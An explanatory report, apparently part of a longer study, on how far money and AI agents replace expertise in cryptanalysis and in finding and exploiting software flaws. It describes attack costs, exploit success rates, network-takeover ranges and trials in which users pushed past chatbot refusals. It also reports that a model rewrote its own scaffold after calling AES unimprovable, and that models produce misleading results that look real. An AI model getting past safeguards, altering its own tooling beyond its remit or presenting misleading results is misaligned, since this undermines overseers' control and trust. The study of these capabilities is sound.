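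Two months later, 1,000 agents reproduced the result without the specialised platform, using general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). Anthropic's announcement of the model reports a time of 30 hours. If that refers to the same run, the total is up to 30,000 agent-hours, compared with 26,400 for a hundred agents working for 11 days. Heavier spending and a better model may thus each have replaced some of the specialised design. Expertise was still involved, since Peng co-authored Martin's account.

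A cheaper example comes from ordinary software. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports spending $20,000 on 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini is a researcher at Anthropic, so an expert directed the agents here too.

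Models also write scaffolds. One team in the AI Cyber Challenge had a model generate more than 90% of its system's code, and finished fourth. A model working on the cipher AES rewrote its own scaffold.

Adding agents does not always help. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Once a single agent did well enough on a task, adding more was unlikely to improve the result. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that agents cooperate well when each has a clearly defined request, but have trouble working as equals. The Fermat proof suited a large team because it divided into thousands of statements that Lean could check separately.

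### What a newcomer can copy

For the user, a general-purpose scaffold is mostly a form of spending. Mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode are free to download and perform about as well as commercial products on many software tasks, so the main expense is tokens. A novice still has to connect the scaffold to the task, but doesn't need to know how to design one.

Specialised scaffolds are better described as stored skill, and copying them transfers only part of that skill. DARPA arranged for all seven finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Zhang and colleagues caution that these systems ran on large cloud clusters, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, and are hard to move to an ordinary user's setting. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 more vulnerabilities with them in a follow-up programme ending in March 2026, but this does not show how well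 others would do with the same code.

Prove2Me is a more encouraging case for copying. In three days, Anthropic researchers used it with three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a major result about writing odd numbers as sums of primes. This suggests a good specialised scaffold can greatly reduce the money needed. But the users were researchers at an AI company, and Lean checked every step. A novice using a copied scaffold on a task without such a check would have neither advantage.

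## What did it take to find new attacks on encryption?

Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in encryption and related schemes. In July 2026, Anthropic published two attacks found by the then unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. It reported that each attack cost about $100,000 in model use, and gave some details of the operators' training. The first attack runs on an ordinary server in a few hours, so anyone can test it. The second would take millions of years to run, so people had to check it by reasoning.

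### HAWK: 60 hours and an attack that runs

A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message. HAWK is a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break most of the schemes now in use. Its designers entered it in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute, where it passed two rounds of expert review over two years. In May 2026 it became one of nine candidates in the third round (The Hacker News, 2026).

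HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mythos found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited and used it to reduce the work of recovering a secret key. Straznickas and Weis (2026) set out the mathematics in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* and identify related lattices that the attack does not affect.

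Breaking HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that its designers published as a practice target, should have taken 2^64 operations. The new attack needs 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. According to *AI model cracks encryption schemes*, Anthropic's program recovers a HAWK-256 key in an average of three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores.

The versions intended for real use still cannot be broken in practice. Breaking HAWK-512 was supposed to take 2^128 operations. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026) puts the new figure at no more than 2^108 and, more speculatively, as little as 2^81. Doubling the key size would restore HAWK's security but make it less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction. The designers withdrew it from the competition the day after Anthropic's announcement.

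The operator who ran the model knew theoretical computer science but did not specialise in lattice cryptography. Several agents worked together in a scaffold similar to Claude Code, with mathematical software and access to published papers. The operator's advice was about project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. One agent rejected the decisive idea too early, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

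Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. At *TasteVal*'s rate of $119 an hour, $100,000 would pay a human researcher for about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work. The experts in NIST's competition had already had longer than that.

Specialists had nevertheless done much of the groundwork. In *HAWK*, van Gent and HAWK co-designer Pulles (2025) had pointed to this kind of symmetry as a new line of attack, while stating that their work did not affect HAWK's security. Saarinen (2026), a cryptographer at Tampere University, notes in the slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients. The operator did not need this knowledge because the agents could read it in the literature.

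### AES: a few messages and a month of checking

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used symmetric cipher, one in which sender and receiver share the same key. It scrambles data by repeating an operation called a round, and one version, AES-128, has ten rounds. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how large a safety margin the full cipher has.

Mythos made an existing attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how one measures the running time. The attacker must still get the owner of the key to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, and then carry out 2^89 operations. A machine performing a trillion operations per second would need about 20 million years.

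An Anthropic researcher built a scaffold that let the model propose ideas and test them by experiment, and asked the model for a better attack on AES. At the end of the first runs, the model reported that AES was too well studied for anyone to improve on past work. The researcher replied that models tend to assume such problems are impossible and need a lot of prompting. The model then rewrote the scaffold to search for new ideas.

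After changing the target to seven rounds, the researcher sent only three more substantive messages: a request for work at the level of a top researcher, a refusal of the model's proposal to switch to a different cipher, and an instruction to ignore easy results. The model produced its main idea within about a week and refined the attack over the next few days, generating a billion output tokens in total.

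None of these messages contained any cryptography, but writing them took judgment. The researcher did not treat the model's pessimistic answers as evidence about AES, and could tell that the results the model first pursued were too minor to publish. A novice might have accepted those answers and stopped. The researcher contributed skill in working with models and a general sense of what counts as research, both of which people can have without knowing anything about ciphers.

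Two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Anthropic reports several hundred hours of human work, including learning the necessary cryptography and preparing the paper, and notes that its researchers are not experts in the field. At the hourly rate in *TasteVal*, 300 such hours would cost $35,700, more than a third of what was spent on the model.

### Attacks that check themselves

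Matthew Green, the cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, argues that verification is now the bottleneck. In his experience, models have become good at producing real results but are much better at producing misleading ones that look real. This hardly matters for the HAWK attack, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. But even the size of the AES improvement is uncertain, since it comes from an analysis on paper that might not hold up in a full implementation.

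Formal proofs in Lean can automate part of the checking, but Lean only confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written. Green points out that an expert often has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

In one of Anthropic's smaller results, Mythos found an attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The best earlier attack required 2^98 pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Anthropic is much more confident in this result because it can pick a random key and check that the attack recovers it. Mythos also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, and made gains of less than tenfold against three other schemes. None of these results affects the full version of LEA or Serpent.

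Checking is a bigger burden for scientists than for criminals, because a criminal needs an attack that runs, and running it shows whether it works. If the full attack is expensive, a smaller version can serve as a test, as HAWK-256 did. But the operator of a long project still has to decide which half-finished ideas deserve more money, and no program can evaluate those.

### Five models on 191 schemes

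The attacks on HAWK and AES are two successes that Anthropic chose to publish. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, with 191 cryptographic schemes taken mainly from four NIST competitions. Its team came from several universities and Anthropic.

The benchmark has two tiers. Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes for which the researchers found no published practical attack, apart from four whose known attacks were too slow for Tier 1. Each appears at full strength and in up to three weakened versions. A further challenge set contains shortened versions of seven ciphers, including AES. The best known attacks on these shortened versions are too slow to run.

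An agent receives the source code of an encryption scheme and must write a program that breaks the scheme, for example by recovering a secret key or forging a message. The benchmark then runs the program against fresh secrets. Each model had two two-hour attempts at each task, and succeeding in either one counted. The table gives the percentage of schemes each model broke.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
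|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Tier 2, easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Tier 2, medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Tier 2, hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Tier 2, full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model of the five, broke 32 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, while Mythos 5 broke 42. GLM-5.2 found no break that the other models missed, and it often handed a problem to a general-purpose solver that did not finish in time.

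The five models together broke 14 Tier 2 schemes at full strength, but this is less alarming than it sounds. Ten of the breaks exploited programming errors in the code the schemes' designers had submitted, and two exploited gaps in the written specification. Only SpoC and KINDI had flaws in the design itself. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same way to recover SpoC's key, so that discovery did not require the strongest model. Only Mythos 5 broke KINDI, and its attack exposed an error in KINDI's published security proof.

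The models may have succeeded on some Tier 1 tasks by recalling the attacks, since descriptions of them are public. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme whose best attack was published after the models' training data ended. None of the six models tested on it reproduced that attack. Four found simpler attacks, which needed more than twice the minimum data that the published attack requires.

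No human guided the agents, but specialists had prepared the tasks and the automatic checks, as in the tests of token budgets. The agents were also told that the scheme could be broken in a reasonable time and that they should keep trying. Someone attacking a cipher with no known weakness cannot honestly give a model that assurance, and does not know when to stop paying for more attempts.

### More time or more knowledge?

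Two further experiments on the same benchmark come close to comparing money with expertise. In one, Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. In the other, they kept the two-hour limit but supplied a paper or note describing the known attack on each Tier 1 scheme. The table shows how many of the 49 schemes each model broke.

| Model | Two hours | Sixteen hours | Two hours, with the attack described |
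|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | not tested | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | not tested | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 47 | 44 |

Extra time let Mythos 5 break five more schemes, while a description of the attack let it break only two more. It had usually worked out what to do but lacked the time to write and run the program. The same was true in Tier 2, where the longer limit turned 57 failures into successes. In about 49 of those cases, the model had already found the weakness in the two-hour run.

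Opus 4.8 gained much more from the description because it often attacked a harder problem than necessary. For example, it would try to recover a secret key when forging a single message would have been enough, and it learned of the easier target from the paper. A specialist watching the run could have given the same advice. So on these schemes, the more capable model needed an expert's knowledge less.

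The comparison has some weaknesses. Part of the gain may be chance, because the agents never opened the document in close to half of the tasks they solved with it available. A written account of a known attack also differs from a human expert. It contains the answer, which no expert could provide for an unbroken cipher, but an expert could look at a failing program and suggest a repair. Fluri and colleagues suspect that modest human help at the end of a long run would raise the scores further, because some failed runs had found a genuine break and lacked only a finished program.

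These agents ran in a general-purpose scaffold that anyone can download. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (2026), however, argues that models stall on serious cryptanalysis without a purpose-built system that connects them to solvers and computing clusters and keeps reproducible records. This is compatible with the agents' results if old and weakened schemes need less support than new research does. Anthropic's researcher built a dedicated scaffold for AES, although the model then redesigned it.

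### A specialist with public models

Saarinen, by contrast, is a specialist who used models that the public could buy. In June 2026 four cryptographers posted a different attack on HAWK. They argued that, if four unproven mathematical assumptions held, it would recover keys in polynomial time, so larger keys would give far less protection than expected. Saarinen set out to implement it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, using perhaps a few hundred prompts over 48 hours.

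The central step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a very small version of the problem. When Saarinen doubled the size, it failed in all 51 trials. One of the four assumptions was wrong, and Saarinen published this finding ten days after the original paper appeared. Cong Ling, who co-wrote the original paper, later acknowledged that colleagues using AI had shown that the assumption was invalid.

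Saarinen's method was very different from Anthropic's. Saarinen extracted the algorithm from the paper, had the models program it in small steps, tested each step and had models from different companies check one another's work. Saarinen thinks people cannot reliably get anything very advanced from a single prompt, and that AI companies give a false impression when they suggest otherwise.

The same approach also produced a new attack, which recovered the secret keys for five puzzles based on McEliece, an older encryption scheme. A research institute in the United Arab Emirates had published the puzzles with cash prizes. Three of the five took only minutes to solve on a laptop. Saarinen estimates that the solutions would have earned $50,000 before the contest closed in 2024. The attack works only for particular settings and does not threaten the standard version of McEliece.

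Saarinen does not say what the model use cost, but a few hundred prompts over two days probably cost far less than $100,000. A specialist who frequently directed cheaper models got publishable results, and so did a non-specialist who gave an expensive model very few directions. This is roughly what one would expect if money and expertise can partly replace each other. But the tasks were not equally hard, because Saarinen's work on HAWK tested an attack that others had already described in detail, while Mythos had to find one.

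### Where the models failed

Aumasson thinks the AES attack is unsurprising and poses no threat. He suggests it is more significant that Mythos found no stronger attack on seven rounds and no attack on the full cipher. He is confident that language models will not break any established cryptographic scheme.

The argument is strongest for symmetric ciphers and for hash functions, which turn data of any length into a short fingerprint. Their designers deliberately remove the patterns that would let an attacker replace a long series of scrambling steps with something simpler. Nearly all attacks on them trace how differences in the input affect the output, and specialists have spent thousands of hours exploring this family of attacks. Aumasson therefore thinks models are unlikely to discover a wholly new class of attack, although they may well find errors in published proofs. Earlier in 2026,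 Aumasson asked models to check the security proofs in papers from a leading conference, and the models found problems in most of them.

This is a forecast, and Aumasson has a personal interest in it as a co-designer of the hash function BLAKE3. Green agrees that symmetric ciphers are robust but is less sure about public-key cryptography, which includes digital signatures. Public-key schemes need a mathematical structure that makes a calculation easy in one direction and hard in the other, and relatively few people have studied the newer schemes, such as HAWK. On this view, $100,000 spent on attacking a recent public-key proposal achieves much more than the same amount spent on attacking AES.

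Later work supports part of that view but also shows that some symmetric designs are weaker than people had thought. In November 2026 MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported that an internal model had produced the first practical attacks on several Tier 2 schemes. One was Waterfall-256, a rejected candidate for a hash standard. Earlier attacks on it were only theoretical, but the model found pairs of inputs with the same hash in 0.045 seconds. It also solved dozens of open puzzles based on the hard problems behind public-key cryptography.

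MiniMax's own research team directed the work, and each attack was judged by whether the program succeeded. Waterfall had received far less scrutiny than AES, so breaking it is weak evidence about the security of ciphers in everyday use. But it does suggest that a capable model can break others among the many neglected schemes.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography that an unreleased Claude model produced. One describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to resist quantum computers. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM. The other three papers strengthen the case for lattice cryptography.

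The attack is even less practical than the one on AES. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations for the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks on the same standards need far fewer operations, but still too many to be practical. The new method matters because the number of operations it needs grows more slowly as one part of the scheme gets larger, and CIRG expects researchers to improve it.

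Checking the results also took scarce expertise. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. Anthropic also supplied proofs in Lean. But at the time of release, no independent mathematician had checked the proofs. Only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, a step that Green thinks often requires an expert. CIRG also used AI models to help estimate the attack's cost.

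Anthropic also said it had found no better attack for conventional computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on those with less mathematical structure. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that the less structured schemes are secure. The strength of that evidence depends on how extensively the model searched for attacks. CIRG has asked AI companies to disclose what they attacked, what withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

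### Was money enough?

The HAWK and AES cases show that an operator does not need to be a cryptographer to find a new attack. It is much less certain that anyone with $100,000 could have done the same, because the operators were researchers at the company that built the model. They had early access to the model and knew how to get good work from it, and the company consulted academics to confirm the findings. Most buyers have none of these advantages. Even Green, a professional cryptographer, wrote of not having "Mythos and $100k to spend".

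Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work, and they had access to Mythos 5 only through their collaborators at Anthropic.

The cost of finding an attack is also uncertain, because the $100,000 figure comes from a project that succeeded. If only one in five such projects succeeded, the expected cost per success would be $500,000. Anthropic names seven schemes on which Mythos made some progress, so the model's attempts clearly did not usually fail, but Anthropic does not list every target the model tried or how much was spent on each. The $100,000 also excludes the operators' salaries and, for AES, the month of checking.

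Nobody has yet given experts and novices the same model and the same budget for cryptanalysis. The attack on HAWK is public, so such a study would need other targets. It could use the unbroken schemes in Tier 2, and the benchmark would check each attempt automatically. With ten cryptographers and ten people from other fields spending $10,000 each, the study would use $200,000 of model time, twice the cost of the HAWK attack.

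None of these attacks breaks encryption in everyday use, which is the more important limit for a criminal. The same models also find programming errors in the software that carries out encryption, and attackers can exploit those errors even when the mathematics is sound.

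## What does it take to find and exploit software flaws?

Claude Mythos Preview has also found programming errors in widely used cryptographic software, some of which would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private messages. These errors were a small part of its findings, which included thousands of serious flaws in operating systems, web browsers and other programs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the search and gives the cost of several parts of it.

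A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a program or input that uses it. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, confirm that it is real, build a working exploit, and then usually move from the first computer to others on the same network. These steps require different mixes of money and skill.

### Finding a flaw

Carlini's team ran Mythos in Claude Code, gave it a program's source code, and asked it in one paragraph to look for a vulnerability. Each agent focused on a different file. The agents found almost all the flaws without further human help. The reported costs in the table appear to cover only the use of the model.

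| Work | Cost | Includes failed runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the operating system OpenBSD, 1,000 runs | under $20,000 | yes |
| The one run that found OpenBSD's most serious flaw | under $50 | no |
| Searching the video library FFmpeg, several hundred runs | about $10,000 | yes |
| An exploit for a known flaw in Linux | under $1,000 | no |
| An exploit combining two known flaws in Linux | under $2,000 | no |

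The flaw lets an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had survived for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure for the successful run "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known which run would succeed. An average run cost up to $20, so $50 would pay for about two. If one run in a thousand finds the flaw, two runs have about a one in 500 chance of finding it. A thousand runs would cost up to $20,000, about 400 times the $50 figure.

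For an attacker who would accept any flaw, however, $20,000 is too high an estimate of the cost per flaw, because the same search produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40, they cost about $500 each, although none was as serious.

Knowing where to look can therefore save a lot of money. If a specialist could reliably rule out nine-tenths of the files, the search would cost $2,000 instead of $20,000, and the saving would pay for about 150 hours of the specialist's time at *TasteVal*'s rate. But Mythos had already ranked the files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, so the specialist would have to improve on that ranking.

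A larger budget achieves less on code that others have already searched thoroughly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the example of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners when Mythos found one low-severity vulnerability and reported four false positives. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools.

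Other organisations found much more. Across 21 of them, newly recorded serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Epoch AI still considers it unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Anthropic had offered selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to use the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on running them. Settling this would require searching the same code with an older model on an equal budget.

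### Can small models find the same flaws?

Some researchers doubted that the discoveries needed an expensive model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, describes a test of eight inexpensive models on a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD. Fort gave the models the piece of code containing the flaw, explained what the code was for, and asked them to assess it. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One of the eight models reconstructed the full explanation, while another assessed the code as sound.

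Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair vulnerabilities, and argues that the system around the model matters more than the model. That conclusion favours AISLE's business, but Fort published the models' full answers so that others could check them.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* (2026) replies that the small models had received most of the answer, because they were told which code to examine and given hints about what might be wrong with it. In an ordinary search, a specialist or a more capable model has to supply that information. The gap between the two OpenBSD costs gives an idea of its value.

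Fort had acknowledged that these tests did not cover a complete search, and expected a well-designed scaffold to isolate the relevant code. Both sides therefore agree that somebody or something must narrow the search, but disagree about whether doing so requires a frontier model.

Small models also raise many false alarms. Fort gave six models the patched FreeBSD code three times each. They wrongly reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. At that rate, scanning 1,000 pieces of code without flaws would produce about 670 false reports. The rate for ordinary code is probably lower, because the patched code closely resembles the flawed version, but even a 5% rate would produce 50 false reports to check.

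AISLE's *System Over Model* then tested whether software could narrow the search. The company built a simple tool that scans an entire program without being told where to look. The tool repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using models as small as the cheapest in Fort's experiment. It also found new flaws in FreeBSD, which the maintainers confirmed. These results are better evidence for AISLE's position, especially the new flaws, because nobody could have designed the tool around them. Specialists built the tool but released it for free.

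Fort also complained in the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* that critics were confusing the small-model experiments with AISLE's real discoveries, which include 15 vulnerabilities in the encryption library OpenSSL. AISLE made those discoveries with a range of models, including Anthropic's, so they are better evidence of what its specialists can achieve than of what the smallest models can.

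*Needles and haystacks*, from another security company, Semgrep, reports that the open model Qwen 3.6 matched the best frontier models in six of eight attempts at one test, while DeepSeek failed all eight. When the models had to examine whole files, Qwen and Claude Opus 4.6 each succeeded where the other failed, so here too a buyer could gain by paying for several models.

### Confirming that it is real

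Confirming a flaw takes little work when software can do it. Many serious vulnerabilities are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space reserved for it. A standard tool detects these errors when the program runs. Using this tool, Carlini and colleagues had no false positives in their FFmpeg search. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reported 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, all of them genuine.

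Logic flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors. A login page that admits people without a password may run without crashing, so a checker has to know what the page is supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos is good at inferring the intended behaviour, but that they cannot verify logic flaws almost perfectly, as they can memory errors. They concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify and partly because the team had experience with them. The low prices they report are therefore for the kind of flaw where money most easily replaces skill.

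A working exploit also proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI suggests that Mythos produces fewer false positives than earlier models partly because it is so good at writing exploits. The lower number of false positives may be its main practical advantage in finding flaws, since people spend less time on worthless reports.

### Building an exploit

Until 2026, exploiting software flaws depended heavily on specialists. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 working exploits when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over a user's computer, but both models faced the same conditions.

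The FreeBSD flaw allows a more direct comparison between a better model and a skilled operator. An independent security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaw with a specialist's guidance. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos, a stronger model, found the flaw and wrote a working exploit after several hours, with no help beyond the initial request.

Flaws remain useful to attackers after a fix is available, because many people are slow to install it. Anthropic gave Mythos a list of 100 known flaws in Linux. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit them succeeded. The two Linux exploits in the table come from this experiment, and each took a day or less. Their prices exclude failed attempts, but this matters much less than it did for OpenBSD. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, the expected cost per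 success is less than twice the price of one attempt. Carlini and colleagues chose the two examples to show the model at its best, so the costs of other exploits may have been higher or lower.

The same account contains the strongest claim about unskilled users. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a way to run programs on somebody else's machine, and by the next morning they had a working exploit. This shows that formal security training is not always necessary, but the engineers were not typical novices. They could presumably program and, like the operators in the HAWK and AES projects, they worked at Anthropic and had early access to the model. Anthropic does not report how many engineers tried, how often they failed or what the successful attempts cost.

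The engineers could at least tell whether they had succeeded. Carlini's team also lacked specialist knowledge of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and warned that their explanations of the two exploits might contain mistakes. But they were very confident that the exploits worked, because running either one gave them full control of the machine.

Mythos found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer. Even after several thousand scans, it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit, because Linux has several layers of protection. Its successful Linux exploits required the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

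*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic worried more about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws and combine them into complete attacks than about its ability to find them. Epoch AI agrees that Mythos improved most in this area. Epoch combined about 15 security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index. The version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to partners in April scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos 5, released in June, was modestly better still.

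The small-model experiments are consistent with this. Fort found that cheap models could explain why the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable and outline a plausible approach, but did not ask them to build and run an exploit. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that another group's replication also did not rule out that Mythos was better at building and running one.

### Moving through a network

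An exploit may give an attacker control of one computer when the valuable data is on another. Taking over a network can require dozens of steps, and one mistake can undo the earlier work. High scores on short exercises are therefore only partial evidence that a model can take over a network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, but these exercises test skills one at a time.

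AISI tests models on longer operations in simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. The first version of Mythos that AISI tested finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps.

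AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", an industrial control systems range, which no model had finished before. With only ten attempts each, the models' difference on "The Last Ones" could easily be chance, so the first completion of "Cooling Tower" is the clearer sign of progress.

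Each attempt at "The Last Ones" could use up to 100 million tokens. At a success rate of six in ten, a complete takeover therefore takes at most about 167 million tokens on average. The models were still improving when they reached that limit.

The operator contributed very little during these runs, but the conditions favoured the model. It started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. There were no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but does not know whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

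AISI has also tested models on a copy of its own research platform with the same defences. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step way to do so for less than £150 in tokens, and the entire project used less than £1,000. As with OpenBSD, the larger figure is the better guide to what a search costs, although it also covers tests of several models and methods.

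Two of the methods found the underlying weakness, one in which a model worked alone and one in which a security researcher directed the model and approved each action. This discovery therefore did not require the researcher's guidance, although engineers had built the autonomous agent. A basic commercial alarm system reported none of the agent's activity as a security problem, but a more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to use credentials. So an attacker on a defended network may need to know which actions will attract attention, and AISI's ranges do not test that skill.

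### Trials with novices and professionals

Few controlled trials have tested how AI affects people with different levels of security skill. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks. The researchers gave a random half of them access to leading chatbots of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

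On the easiest attack, AI increased the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. Most of the estimated gains in completion were not statistically significant, and neither were those in speed, so these figures are weak evidence that AI narrows the gap between the two groups. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so there is little evidence about who benefits from AI on those.

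The novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI mainly gave them enough basic knowledge or motivation to get started. Safeguards also limited the help. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more further messages to get an answer.

These results were soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial had eight hours. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stopped responding.

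No novices took part in this follow-up. The researchers knew how to operate the agent and knew the challenges were solvable, and one model used progress that a different model had left on the target system. The models were also newer than those in the trial, so the agent software may not be the only cause of the improvement. But the gap in cost and time is so large that these factors are unlikely to explain all of it. For attacks of this difficulty, the main skill the user still needed was installing and running Claude Code.

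A smaller experiment examined reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) had 24 novices and 24 experts analyse two programs, with AI assistance for one of them, chosen at random. The researchers scored each person's explanation and divided the score by the time taken. AI helped the experts little but roughly doubled the novices' score per minute, to a level that did not differ significantly from the experts'.

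Individual results varied widely around the average. Five of the ten people who did best with AI were novices, as were nine of the ten who did worst. The best group asked the AI 29 questions on average and the worst group asked 37, but this difference could be due to chance. Basque and colleagues conclude that the number of questions matters less than knowing which part of the program to ask about, and when. Three participants reported a nonexistent vulnerability that the AI had suggested.

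Newer agents can do the same work without a human partner. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the two programs to nine models and compared their explanations with those of the best human participants. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K3 scored within one point of the human standard on both programs, on a scale that went up to seven. The other six models were less consistent. When the researchers gave the models a more readable form of the code, the open-weight models improved substantially, but the frontier models did not change significantly. As with the known attacks on ciphers, the more capable models depended less on preparation by a specialist.

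Both programs were small. In a sample of 4,000 real programs, 1.9% to 39.1%, depending on the type, were too long for even a model with a million-token limit to read at once. Doria and colleagues therefore expect larger programs to require a more selective search, which may make human guidance more valuable.

A large hacking contest produced the opposite pattern from the trials. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes NeuroGrid, a three-day contest in which 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted up to 36 challenges. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Less skilled teams using AI had weaker results.

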